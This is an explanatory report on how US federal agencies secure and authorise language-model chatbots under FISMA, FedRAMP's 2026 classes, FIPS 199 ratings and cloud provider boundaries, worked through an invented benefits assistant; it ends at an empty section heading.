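# Security requirements for US government AI chatbots: FedRAMP, NIST SP 800-53 and Defense Department impact levels

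## The approvals a federal chatbot needs and who gives them

A US government chatbot takes typed questions from the public or from staff and answers them in ordinary language. Most current ones use a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce an answer one word fragment at a time. Few agencies could train such a model, so agencies rent one from a commercial provider as a cloud service. The questions, and sometimes government records about the people asking, therefore pass through computers that the agency does not own or run.

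Federal security law covers those computers as well as the agency's own. Two approvals matter for a civilian agency. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration (GSA), certifies that a cloud service meets its rules. An agency official then decides whether to accept the risk of running the agency's particular system, a decision called the authorisation to operate (ATO). Both approvals draw on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy requirements ("controls") from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Defense Department must also approve a cloud service before it may hold military data.

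In this invented example, a federal agency that pays benefits wants to put a chatbot, the benefits assistant, on its website. Version 1 uses the agency's published pages to answer questions from anonymous visitors. Version 2 lets people sign in and looks up their cases.

### The parts of a hosted chatbot

Suppose someone asks the assistant whether a part-time job will reduce a payment. The agency's software searches a retrieval store, an indexed collection of the agency's documents, for the passages closest to the question. It adds them to the system prompt, the agency's standing instructions that users don't normally see, and sends everything to the provider's inference service, the hardware and software that run the model. The service processes the text using the model weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine the output.

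In version 2, the model may output a request to use a connected tool, such as a search of the case database. The agency's software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Conversation logs keep the question and answer, and often the retrieved passages and tool results.

Federal standards set three aims for protecting all this. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it. Availability means that people can reliably get to it when they need it. Each aim means something different for each part.

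| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody steals the model, or extracts agency records from a version trained on them | The weights in use are the ones the provider tested | The provider can reload a sound copy after a failure |
| Inference service | One customer's text does not reach another customer or unauthorised staff | The service runs the model version and settings that the agency chose | Answers still arrive when demand is high |
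| System prompt | Outsiders do not learn the instructions, which in any case should hold no passwords | Only authorised staff can edit the instructions | The right version loads with every question |
| Retrieval store | Users receive only passages they may see | Passages match current agency rules, and nobody has planted text among them | The search works and covers new documents |
| Connected tools | A lookup returns the signed-in person's case and no other | The chatbot cannot alter a record without permission | The database responds, or the assistant reports that it cannot |
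| Conversation logs | Only staff with a need can read what people typed | Entries are complete, so investigators can rely on them | Staff can find entries for as long as the law requires the agency to keep them |

The provider manages the model weights and the inference service. The agency usually controls much of the rest of the system, though it may rent those parts too. NIST is writing guidance for this kind of system. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings among the components that need protection.

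Version 1 of the benefits assistant draws on public pages, but its logs can still hold confidential information because people type personal details into question boxes even when nobody asks for them. Integrity matters just as much, since a false deadline in one page of the retrieval store could reach thousands of applicants before anyone noticed. Version 2 adds a route from the public internet to private case files, which creates a danger of prompt injection, where text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The three aims poorly capture another risk, that a language model can misstate a benefit rule even when every part in the table is secure and working.

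### Who is responsible for what

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), codified in the U.S. Code under *Federal agency responsibilities*, requires the head of each agency to protect its information and systems in proportion to the harm that a breach would cause. The duty also covers systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, so an agency that rents a model from a hosting company remains responsible for its security. Agencies must also test their security controls at least once a year and keep procedures for detecting and reporting incidents.

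NIST writes the security standards that FISMA requires federal agencies to follow, but it does not inspect chatbots. FIPS 199 and FIPS 200 require an agency to rate each system as low, moderate or high impact according to the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do. SP 800-53 lists the security controls, and its companion volume, SP 800-53B, groups them into a baseline, or starting set, for each rating.

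The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, created FedRAMP in December 2011 so that each agency would not have to assess every cloud provider from scratch. Congress put the programme into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022. One assessment of a model service can now serve many agencies. Under section 3613 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, the assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate" for an agency's use in its own ATO. Another section requires GSA to maintain a secure means of storing and sharing the packages.

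OMB's then director, Shalanda Young, set out detailed policy in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), also known as M-24-15. The memorandum rescinded its 2011 predecessor, gave FedRAMP a new scope and governance structure, and required agencies to update their own policies to match. FedRAMP does not enforce agencies' compliance. According to its *Federal Agencies* page, officials who ignore the process answer to auditors: OMB, the inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office.

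The Act's repeal clause takes effect on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews the Act. A note in the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* dates the repeal five years after 23 December 2022. The trade publication MeriTalk gives the end of fiscal year 2027, about three months earlier, but the statute is the better authority.

The Defense Department adds its own requirements to these. Before a cloud service may hold the department's data, it needs a provisional authorisation from the department at one of four impact levels, IL2, IL4, IL5 or IL6, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. An official in the military organisation concerned must still issue an ATO for the system that uses the service. The benefits assistant needs no provisional authorisation because it is a civilian system with no military data.

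### Why a certified model is not an approved chatbot

A FedRAMP certification is not the only approval a federal chatbot needs, though vendors often advertise it as if it were. FedRAMP says an agency should never issue an authorization to operate (ATO) for a cloud service alone. The ATO is for the agency's information system, which uses the cloud service as an outside component.

An assessor who examines a model service can check how the provider separates customers, patches servers and controls its own staff's access, but cannot know whether a particular agency will connect the model to a case database or let the lookup tool read every file in it. An agency could therefore build a dangerous chatbot on the same certified service that another agency uses safely.

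FISMA is in some tension with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. FISMA holds the agency head responsible for security even when a contractor does the work, while the Act requires the agency to presume that someone else's assessment is adequate. That presumption covers evidence about the provider's work, and the agency must still judge its own use of the service. An agency may ask a provider to clarify anything in the package. But under FedRAMP's agency rules (2026), it must not demand additional information or materials unless the agency head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. This constrains agencies that use language models, because they might well want to know more about a model's behaviour than a cloud security package contains.

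### The vocabulary of 2026

In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced most of its scattered guidance with a single rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, and changed many of its terms, so anyone who looks up these rules will find both old and new ones. *What's Changing in 2026* explains that too many people, inside and outside government, had mistaken a "FedRAMP authorization" for an acceptance of risk on behalf of the whole government. FedRAMP now uses the word "certification" to distinguish its approval from an agency's authorisation to operate.

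| Until 2026 | Under the Consolidated Rules | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | FedRAMP certification | The statute keeps the old term |
| FedRAMP Ready | Class A | An entry grade, with no old impact level behind it |
| Low, Moderate, High | Class B, Class C, Class D | Only a rough match |
| Third-party assessment organisation (3PAO) | Independent assessor | Often the same firms |
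| Provider's system security plan | Certification package overview and security decision record | Agencies still write security plans for their own systems |
| Provider's continuous monitoring | Ongoing certification | Agencies must still monitor their own systems continuously |

The change from levels to classes is the one most likely to mislead. FedRAMP defines a class by how much assurance information the provider commits to supplying, and how often. It warns that some companies with excellent security will pay only for Class A or B. A Class B service may even suit some moderate-impact or high-impact systems if the agency adds its own safeguards. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the classes as representing the level of security that a service provides, and Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Levels Explained* treats the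 change as mostly a relabelling. Those descriptions are close enough for a provider that already held a Moderate authorisation and is now in Class C, but they are wrong for an agency choosing a service.

The term "impact level" has been used in three ways. Agencies still use it for the low, moderate or high grade they give their own systems under FIPS 199. FedRAMP used it for its old grades for cloud services, which the classes have replaced. The Defense Department uses it for its own levels, IL2 to IL6.

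FedRAMP offers two types of certification during the changeover. For Rev5, the older type, an assessor checks each security control. The newer type, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes that the provider must continually show to be true. The Consolidated Rules, released on 24 June 2026, apply to both types, starting on different dates. According to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*, adoption became optional on 4 July 2026 and becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027.

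According to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* page, new 20x applicants have had to follow the rules since 4 July, while new Rev5 applicants have until January. The rules for agencies also took effect on 4 July, with no grace period. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, but it intends to keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028. *Time for a Change* (2026), a summary from the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the end of 2028 as a fixed end date, which is firmer than FedRAMP's own wording.

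A second change of vocabulary, unrelated to cloud security, came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under this executive order, federal departments write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in websites, reports, policy documents and correspondence, but not in statutes. Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The new term therefore covers the same technology, and "SI" on a government page does not necessarily mean a machine that surpasses human ability.

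Guidance can be hard to find because the government has changed its terms. NIST renamed its guidance project on 20 October 2026, from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), but did not update earlier publications, so a search for one name will miss documents that use the other. Other agencies are less consistent, and Giella found both "AI" and "super intelligence" on a single State Department page. The order to change terms set no date for agencies to finish switching, as Inside the Suits notes in *The government stops saying AI* (2026), so the mixture may last for some time. Defense Department cloud requirements can also appear under "Department of War", a name that an earlier order introduced.

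### The order of the work

FedRAMP's guide, *Initial Agency Authorization*, tells agencies to start with their own needs, and warns against starting with a copy of the provider's controls. The agency first writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, what information it will handle, which systems it will connect to and which uses are forbidden. It then categorizes the system under FIPS 199 and selects controls to match. The two versions of the benefits assistant may end up with different categories and controls, because published pages and personal case files differ in their potential for harm.

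The agency compares certified services only after that. It needs to know exactly which features the certification covers, since a provider may sell a new model or a web search function outside the assessment boundary, the set of components that an assessor must examine. Before choosing, it also reads the provider's secure configuration guide to check whether it can connect its own sign-in system, set how long the service keeps conversations, and send the service's event records to its own security monitoring. A service with a strong certification may not support all three.

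A small pilot can resolve some of the uncertainty. Agency policy may allow a short pilot that uses only public or otherwise negligible-impact information, which would permit version 1 but not version 2. The agency sets the users, data, duration and exit criteria beforehand, and must still follow authorisation, privacy and records rules. A Class A service can support such a pilot, but agencies should not authorise a Class A service for more than 12 months unless its provider is seeking a higher class.

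Next the agency configures the service, builds its own parts around it and tests them. It relies on the FedRAMP package for the provider's side and produces its own evidence for the rest, such as showing that sign-in works, the right logs arrive and staff can carry out the incident procedures. The authorising official receives this evidence with a statement of the remaining risk. If the official accepts the risk, the ATO should identify the approved use, information, boundary, required settings and any restrictions. An ATO for version 1 would therefore not cover version 2, even if the model and provider stayed the same.

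The agency sends FedRAMP a copy of the ATO letter and begins monitoring the chatbot. It checks the parts it controls, such as staff access and the contents of the retrieval store, and relies on the provider's reports for the rest. The provider must report every quarter on changes, accepted weaknesses and incidents. FedRAMP recommends that a senior security official at the agency read these reports. If a report raises concerns serious enough that the authorising official would probably withdraw the ATO, the agency must notify FedRAMP, because other agencies may be relying on the same service.

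## Deciding how much protection the chatbot's data needs

An agency has to judge how much harm a failure of its system could do before it chooses controls or compares cloud services. This step is called security categorisation. The agency uses three NIST documents: SP 800-60 to help list the kinds of information the chatbot will hold, FIPS 199 to rate each kind, and FIPS 200 to combine the ratings into one level for the whole system. This process doesn't cover classified information or national security systems, and the Defense Department grades military data for cloud services on its own scale.

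### From information types to a system rating

An information type is a category such as medical, financial or investigative information. In *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, the second volume of SP 800-60, Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008) catalogued the types common across government, from tax credits to disability payments, and suggested provisional ratings for them. They described the ratings as a first step and did not want auditors to treat them as a definitive checklist. An agency can therefore depart from a suggested rating, but it should write down why.

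Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), an agency separately estimates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability for each type of information.

| Rating | Expected harm | Effect on the agency's work | Financial loss | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Main functions continue, noticeably less well | Minor | Minor |
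| Moderate | Serious | Main functions continue, significantly less well | Significant | Significant, but not death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | The agency cannot perform at least one main function | Major | Severe, including death or life-threatening injury |

NIST attached no dollar figures to "minor" or "significant" and left each organisation to apply the definitions in its own context, so two agencies could reasonably rate similar chatbots differently. Harm to one person counts as well as harm to the agency. A missed benefit payment that is trivial in a budget of billions may be serious for the family that expected it. Losing privacy that a person is legally entitled to also counts as harm.

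The agency writes the result in a standard notation, where SC stands for security category:

SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

NIST's own example of public information on a web server comes close to the benefits assistant:

SC public information = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

An agency may use NA ("not applicable") only for the confidentiality of an information type, never for a system, because every system contains settings and passwords that need some protection. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, rated confidentiality low in nearly the same example. The difference disappears when the agency rates the whole system, because low is the minimum rating for a system.

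The agency rates the system by taking the highest rating for each of the three aims across all the information types. NIST gives the example of a purchasing system that holds both sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The system therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information.

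FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), then sets the system's overall impact level at the highest of those three ratings, so the purchasing system is moderate-impact. NIST calls this the "high water mark" and uses it because the three aims depend on each other. For instance, someone who steals a chatbot administrator's password has breached confidentiality and can then breach integrity by rewriting the system prompt.

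Federal law provides no waivers from FIPS 200. An agency may omit a control from the baseline for the system's overall impact level only where NIST's tailoring guidance allows it.

### Rating the benefits assistant

The pages behind version 1 are already public, so their confidentiality needs no protection, but their integrity takes more thought. One SP 800-60 type that fits them is policy and guidance development, which includes guidelines that help people interpret regulations. Stine and colleagues gave it a provisional rating of low for all three aims, reasoning that tampering with such web pages or emails would usually do only limited damage to an agency's mission.

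But people will use the assistant to decide whether and when to apply for money. If an intruder changed a filing deadline in the retrieval store from 30 days to 60, applicants who trusted the answer could lose a benefit they were entitled to, and some would not find out until the agency rejected their claims. That is significant harm to individuals, so the agency should raise integrity to moderate. Availability can stay low as long as people can still read the same rules on the website or call an office. If the agency planned to close the phone line, it would have to reconsider the availability rating.

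FIPS 199 makes it hard to count a model's own mistakes as a loss of integrity. The law it quotes defines integrity as guarding against "improper" modification, which might cover a model garbling a rule as it paraphrases. But NIST defines a loss of integrity more narrowly, as the *unauthorized* modification or destruction of information. The moderate rating therefore has to be based on the risk of tampering. It will bring in controls against tampering, but the agency must test separately whether the system gives correct answers when nobody has tampered with it.

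Visitors' questions are the other main information type in version 1. If the agency asks for no names, removes obvious identifiers and keeps the text briefly, it can defend a low rating for their confidentiality. The system's rating is then:

SC version 1 = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

Version 1 is therefore a moderate-impact system because of integrity alone.

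The case lookups in version 2 add identity details, income and the events that entitle someone to a payment. SP 800-60 has information types for all of these, and it notes that personal information covered by the Privacy Act will often need a moderate confidentiality rating. That rating suits an ordinary benefits file, because its exposure could lead to fraud or embarrassment. Integrity is also moderate, even if the assistant can only read the files, because a person shown the wrong case status may miss the chance to appeal. The logs now connect questions to named people, so they need a higher confidentiality rating as well.

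| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benefit rules (both versions) | NA | Moderate | Low |
| Anonymous questions and logs (version 1) | Low | Low | Low |
| Case files and sign-in data (version 2) | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Logs of signed-in conversations (version 2) | Moderate | Low | Low |
| **Version 1 as a system** | **Low** | **Moderate** | **Low** |
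| **Version 2 as a system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

Both versions are moderate-impact systems and start from the same baseline, even though version 2 could expose thousands of private files and version 1 could not. The overall level does not reflect that difference, so the agency should consider all three ratings when it tailors the baseline.

Some benefits files would raise version 2's rating to high. If they include the current addresses of people hiding from violent partners, a leak could get someone killed. The agency could accept the high rating for the whole system or block the assistant from accessing those files.

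NIST is revising the guidance, and the changes would affect version 2. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an early working draft, proposes that agencies consider more explicitly the problems a security failure could cause individuals. It also proposes aligning the information types with the government's register of controlled unclassified information. The draft contains no new provisional ratings.

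### What people type and what documents add up to

Data from a form is easiest to categorise because the agency knows what each box will contain, but people can type anything into a chatbot. Someone asking about part-time work may mention that they are recovering from surgery, name their employer and paste in a Social Security number. The agency must rate the information that will actually be in the system, including details it didn't ask for.

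A notice beside the box helps, though some people will ignore it. Software can detect and remove strings that look like Social Security numbers, but it must run on the agency's side before the text goes to the model provider. If it only cleans the logs, the provider has already received the number. A story about an illness is harder to detect than a number. NIST's *Data Classification Practices*, a draft guide open for comment until 30 March 2026, shows how organisations can use commercial tools to find and label sensitive material in unstructured data, which includes chat logs. During a pilot, staff could review a sample of conversations to check whether the low rating still fits. If many contain health or financial details, the confidentiality rating should rise to moderate, even in version 1.

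The provider may also hold its own records about the same conversations. FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as the information that an agency or its authorised users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to the cloud service. This includes a visitor's question, since the agency's software supplies it. The definition excludes account information, analytics, telemetry and similar metadata that the provider generates. A count of words processed is plainly metadata, but it is less clear whether the exclusion covers a label that the provider automatically adds to mark a conversation as being about disability. Such a label could reveal something private. FedRAMP notes that a contract can require the provider to protect more than the definition covers, so the agency should specify in the contract how such unclear cases are treated.

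Documents in the retrieval store can also be more sensitive together than they are separately. Suppose the agency helps the assistant answer harder questions by adding an internal staff manual on checking claims, a table of the amounts that trigger a manual review, and a schedule showing when each office is short of staff. Each document might deserve a low confidentiality rating by itself, but together they could tell a fraudster how large a claim to make, and where and when to make it. A determined reader could already piece this together, but a language model can do it in response to one question.

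Taking the highest rating does not detect this problem, because the highest of three low ratings is still low. Stine and colleagues list a system's "aggregate information content", use and connections to other systems among the factors that should shape its category. The agency can therefore treat the collection as a separate information type and rate what someone could learn from all of it. It would need to redo this rating whenever staff add a new set of documents. The same applies to logs, since a year of harmless questions from one person may together reveal an illness or a divorce.

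### Matching the category to a FedRAMP class

A FedRAMP class measures assurance information rather than potential harm, so no class corresponds exactly to an agency's category. FedRAMP does indicate in general terms where each class is likely to be adequate. In the table, a compensating control is a safeguard that makes up for one the service lacks.

| Class | Where FedRAMP considers it adequate | Likely use for the benefits assistant |
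|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses, such as processing public information | A short pilot of version 1 |
| B | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with compensating controls | Version 1, if the agency protects integrity itself |
| C | Most low-impact and moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with compensating controls | Either version |
| D | Most systems at any impact level | Either version, probably at unnecessary cost |

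How independent a class is of the data's sensitivity depends on which certification type the provider chose. For 20x, the certification rules from FedRAMP (2026) mostly support the official account that the two are independent, because the higher classes require more proof. A Class B provider *should* have at least one automated way to check each Key Security Indicator, while a Class C provider must have at least two and a Class D provider at least four. Class C also requires six months of past measurements, and Class D requires 18.

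For Rev5, a higher class also brings a longer list of controls. The minimum list for Class B omits AC-4, which governs where information may flow inside a system, and AC-6, which limits each account to the access it needs. The Class C list includes both. A Class B provider may well apply them anyway, but the agency cannot assume this from the class. Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the classes as levels of security is therefore more accurate for Rev5 than FedRAMP's warnings suggest. FedRAMP has itself encouraged that description, writing on its blog in July 2026 that Class C "replaces the FedRAMP Moderate impact level".

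FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* says the classes "loosely align" with the impact levels. The match is not exact because providers tailor their controls differently, and because an agency may safely use a service rated lower than the system around it if the agency adds safeguards or restricts the information that reaches the service. The page matches classes to individual security objectives, such as confidentiality, as well as to whole systems. This is useful for version 1, whose only moderate rating is for integrity.

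The agency could run version 1 on a Class B model service and protect integrity with its own measures. It might require two people to approve each change to the retrieval store, compare the stored pages with the official website every night and put a link to the source page under every answer. None of these measures would reveal whether someone had altered the model at the provider, so the agency would still need to read what the package contains about such changes.

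Version 2 is harder to fit to Class B because private case details pass through computers the agency cannot inspect, so Class C is the natural starting point. Alternatively, the agency could design the system so the model never receives the case file. Ordinary software could show a signed-in person the status of their claim, while the model answered only general questions about the rules. The whole system would still be moderate for confidentiality, but the part that runs on the rented model would handle much less sensitive information.

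### When the rating is wrong

The easiest mistake with version 1 is to rate it low because its pages are public. The agency would then start from the low baseline and might choose a Class B service without adding protection for integrity. The authorising official would accept a risk that the paperwork did not describe. Correcting the rating after launch could also be slow, because a provider has to apply for a new certification to move up a class, and the agency has little power to demand extra evidence in the meantime. The agency might have to change providers or take the assistant offline.

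A correct rating can also become too low. Connecting a case database or loading internal manuals changes the information in the system, even if the chatbot looks the same to users. The agency should repeat the categorisation before making such a change.

Rating everything high to be safe has drawbacks. FedRAMP expects services in higher classes to cost more to buy and run, and the agency would have fewer models to choose from because some providers stop at Class A or B. The agency would also have to apply the high baseline, or justify each departure from it, to protect pages that are already public. Meanwhile, applicants would keep waiting on the phone or ask a commercial chatbot that may not have the agency's current rules.

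## Drawing the boundary and dividing the work between model host and agency

After rating its data, the agency must work out which computers and people will handle it and who has to protect each part. The provider draws a boundary around its cloud service, and an independent assessor examines what is inside. The agency draws a larger boundary around its whole system. In a May 2026 preview of its agency rules, FedRAMP (2026) described the agency's system as one "that includes the cloud service offering in its boundary".

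### What the assessor must examine

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to identify every information resource likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Those resources make up the certified service. The rule is broad because FedRAMP defines "handle" as any possible action taken with information, including reviewing or disposing of it. Information resources include policies and employees as well as servers and programs. FedRAMP defines "likely" as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", which leaves the provider considerable room for judgement.

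FedRAMP proposed this test in April 2025, in *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, as a simpler replacement for its old approach to boundaries. According to the assessment firm Schellman, the earlier draft guidance never became final because people could not agree on how much protection different types of data needed. Schellman says the new rules leave the decision about scope to the provider. Its summary mentions resources that "store, process, or transmit" federal data, which is narrower than FedRAMP's wording. An employee who reads a conversation on a screen arguably does none of those things, but still handles the data.

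Metadata needs a separate check. The definition of federal customer data excludes metadata that the provider generates, but the scope rules still include metadata in the assessment if it is likely to affect the security of that data. A record of which agency accounts can call the model, and with what permissions, would probably be included because it could help an intruder, while a monthly count of words processed rarely would be.

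Some of what a model service uses will lie outside the assessment. FedRAMP calls anything not entirely inside it a third-party information resource, so the label can fit another product from the same company. If such a resource is likely to handle or affect federal customer data, the provider must document four things:

- how it uses and configures the resource
- why it uses the resource
- what it has done to reduce the possible effect on the data
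- which compensating controls are in place

Suppose a model host sends some queries to an outside search engine. In the entry for that engine, the host might explain that the model needs recent facts, and that the engine receives short queries and returns web pages. The host might add that software strips names from the queries, and that the host scans the returned pages for hidden instructions because it cannot inspect the engine's security.

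The scope rules require this documentation but do not require the search engine to have its own certification, so a certified service can depend on uncertified ones. Since 2 November 2026, product pages on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalogue of certified services, have had a tab for third-party resources. The tab separates certified resources from the others and shows how the service uses each one, so an agency can check them before requesting the full package. The package must explain how information flows through the service.

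Existing services of both types do not have to follow the scope rules until their first independent assessment that starts after 1 January 2027. An agency reviewing a package in December 2026 may therefore still find a boundary drawn the old way. Because these assessments are annual, some services could keep their old boundaries for most of 2027. These probably include the large cloud platforms with Class D certifications, because FedRAMP is still preparing its pilot for 20x Class D.

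### Applying the test to a language model

The scope rules do not mention language models, so a provider has to apply the general test to each part, including embeddings and safety classifiers. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, and a retrieval store uses them to find similar passages. Safety classifiers are models or programs that check questions and answers for harmful content.

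| Part of the service | Inside the assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Altered weights could corrupt every answer |
| Prompts and answers | Yes | They contain what people typed and the passages the agency's software added |
| Conversation logs | Yes | They hold copies of the same text |
| Embeddings | Yes | They carry the meaning of agency documents, and an attacker may be able to recover some of the text |
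| Safety classifiers | Yes | They read the questions and answers |
| Web search | Yes, or documented as a third-party resource | Queries can carry a person's words out, and results can carry an attacker's instructions in |
| Human abuse review | Yes | Reviewers read conversations, so they and their workstations handle the data |
| Usage counts for billing | Usually not | They seldom affect the security of the data |
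| An app that staff install on their own devices | Usually not | FedRAMP excludes separately delivered software that the provider does not fully manage |

The weights are harder to place than the table suggests. The copy on the host's servers is clearly inside the boundary, but someone could have planted a weakness in the model during training, before the host received it. A host that gets finished weights from another company could treat that company as a third-party resource and record how it checks the files. It could also leave the developer out, arguing that training ended before any federal data arrived. Both readings fit the word "likely", so an agency that cares about this risk should look for the provider's reasoning in the package.

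Web search is a different problem because the agency can expose users' personal information by changing one setting. If version 2 of the benefits assistant had search switched on, the model might send part of a message such as "I lost my job at the Dayton plant in March after my operation" to a search engine as a query. The agency doesn't need search, since the answers should come from its own pages and case files.

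### Three ways to divide the controls

An agency inherits a control when the underlying service already satisfies it. The agency's security plan then names the provider and cites the evidence in the FedRAMP package, and nobody tests the control again. The provider and the agency each implement part of a shared control, and the agency must produce evidence for its part. The agency alone is responsible for the remaining controls.

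How much the agency inherits depends on what it rents. It might write its own application and call a model that a cloud company hosts, perhaps in a government cloud region (data centres reserved for government and other eligible customers). It might buy a finished chatbot as a service. Or it might run open weights, which anyone can download, on certified cloud servers. The table shows a typical division of the work, though the contract and the certification package settle the details.

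| Part | Own application, hosted model | Finished chatbot | Open weights on certified servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and core network | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| Software that runs the model | Inherited | Inherited | Agency, or shared if the host supplies it |
| Storage and version of the weights | Shared | Mostly inherited | Agency |
| Safety classifiers | Shared | Mostly inherited | Agency |
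| System prompt, retrieval and tools | Agency | Shared | Agency |
| Users' accounts and access to records | Agency | Shared | Agency |
| Conversation logs | Shared | Shared | Agency |

An agency that uses a hosted model avoids running expensive hardware but remains responsible for most of the parts where a chatbot can do harm. The agency writes the system prompt, fills the retrieval store and decides which systems the connected tools may reach. Those systems may include a case database that the host doesn't know about and therefore cannot protect.

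With a finished chatbot, the provider does more of this work, because it builds the screens, the search and the conversation history. The agency still decides who may sign in, which documents to connect and which features to turn off. These products work well for staff who want help with drafting or research. They work less well for the benefits assistant, because someone would still have to build and test the lookup that prevents one claimant from seeing another's file.

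Open weights give the agency the most control, because the model changes only when the agency changes it, but also the most work. In its *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, reviewed on 24 September 2026, Google Cloud takes responsibility for its serving infrastructure and for the custom-built containers, or software packages, that it supplies for running such models. But it leaves customers to secure their own deployments of third-party models and does not check whether those deployments comply. Microsoft tells customers who deploy models to its "managed compute", or dedicated virtual machines, that they manage that infrastructure themselves. The agency would have to confirm that the weights came from the real developer, patch the surrounding software and build its own logging.

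An open-weight model doesn't have to involve all this work, because the agency's share depends on who operates the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers several open-weight models through Bedrock, its hosted model service, and an agency that uses one there inherits much the same controls as it would with a proprietary model.

### Which models and features the platforms include

All three large cloud companies have had generative AI services inside certified boundaries since at least 2025. Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI GPT4o Chases Other Cloud AI Services with Federal Security Approval* (2024) dates the certification of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, to 2023 in the commercial cloud and August 2024 in Azure Government. Google's equivalent followed in March 2025, according to Gupta and Rison's *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP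 High* (2025). Most of the companies' pages still use the old terms High and Moderate, which correspond roughly to Class D and Class C.

Microsoft and AWS run separate government regions, while Google Cloud uses its ordinary data centres and relies on software called Assured Workloads to enforce the restrictions. An agency must put its Gemini for Government resources in a suitably configured Assured Workloads folder. A project created elsewhere in the same Google account would not meet Google's conditions, even if it called the same model.

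A civilian agency may not need a government region. Microsoft holds High certifications for both commercial Azure and Azure Government. The government version adds contractual commitments to store customer data in the United States and to limit potential access to screened US persons. Version 2 of the benefits assistant needs roughly Class C, so commercial Azure could suit it if the agency does not require those commitments.

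An agency using commercial Azure should still choose a deployment type that keeps processing in the United States, because Microsoft describes the certification as covering its public regions there. With the "Global" type, stored data stays in the location the customer chose, but Microsoft may process questions and answers in any country where it runs the model. Google offers some models only through global endpoints, network addresses that do not tie a request to one region, and a customer that needs its data to stay in the country must block them itself.

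AWS tracks certification model by model. As of May 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* has one column for commercial US regions at Moderate and another for GovCloud, its government regions, at High, and some models are marked in only one. AWS has added models in batches. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) covered two Claude models from Anthropic, two Llama models from Meta, and Bedrock's features for agents, document retrieval, content filtering and model evaluation. OpenAI's GPT models, its open-weight GPT OSS models and NVIDIA's Nemotron models followed on 25 June 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

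Google certifies its main services and then lists exceptions. In an April 2026 list, Google Cloud warned that a feature of an authorised service might not itself be authorised. Under the September guidance, "Web Grounding for Enterprise", which lets a model draw on web pages, is authorised at High, but the similar Grounding with Google Search is among the features that the agency may need to turn off. A cache that keeps data in memory is authorised, but one that saves it to durable storage is not.

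Google leaves several unauthorised features available by default, including memory of past conversations, grounding with Google Maps, and image and video generation with its Imagen and Veo models. The customer can disable these but not some others, such as connections to certain kinds of database. For those, Google advises customers to assess the risk and train staff not to use them. That may work for a small team of administrators, but it is a weak safeguard for thousands of employees, and the authorising official should treat the features as a remaining risk.

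The authorisation of safety classifiers also differs by platform. Google lists Model Armor, its filter for prompts and responses, as authorised at High, and AWS has approval for Bedrock's Guardrails in GovCloud. Microsoft's October 2025 lists include Azure AI Content Safety, a separate product from Azure OpenAI's own filters, for Azure Government but not for commercial Azure. An agency using commercial Azure that wanted Content Safety as a second check would need to ask about its status.

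Coverage of the same model can also differ between clouds. Google and AWS both include Claude models in their lists. In Microsoft's model catalogue, according to an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum stored in May 2026, Anthropic ran Claude on infrastructure it managed itself, while Microsoft handled billing and sign-in. That arrangement may have changed since, but if it has not, an agency cannot assume that Azure's certification covers Claude just because the catalogue shows it beside Azure OpenAI.

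### What the host keeps, reads and learns from

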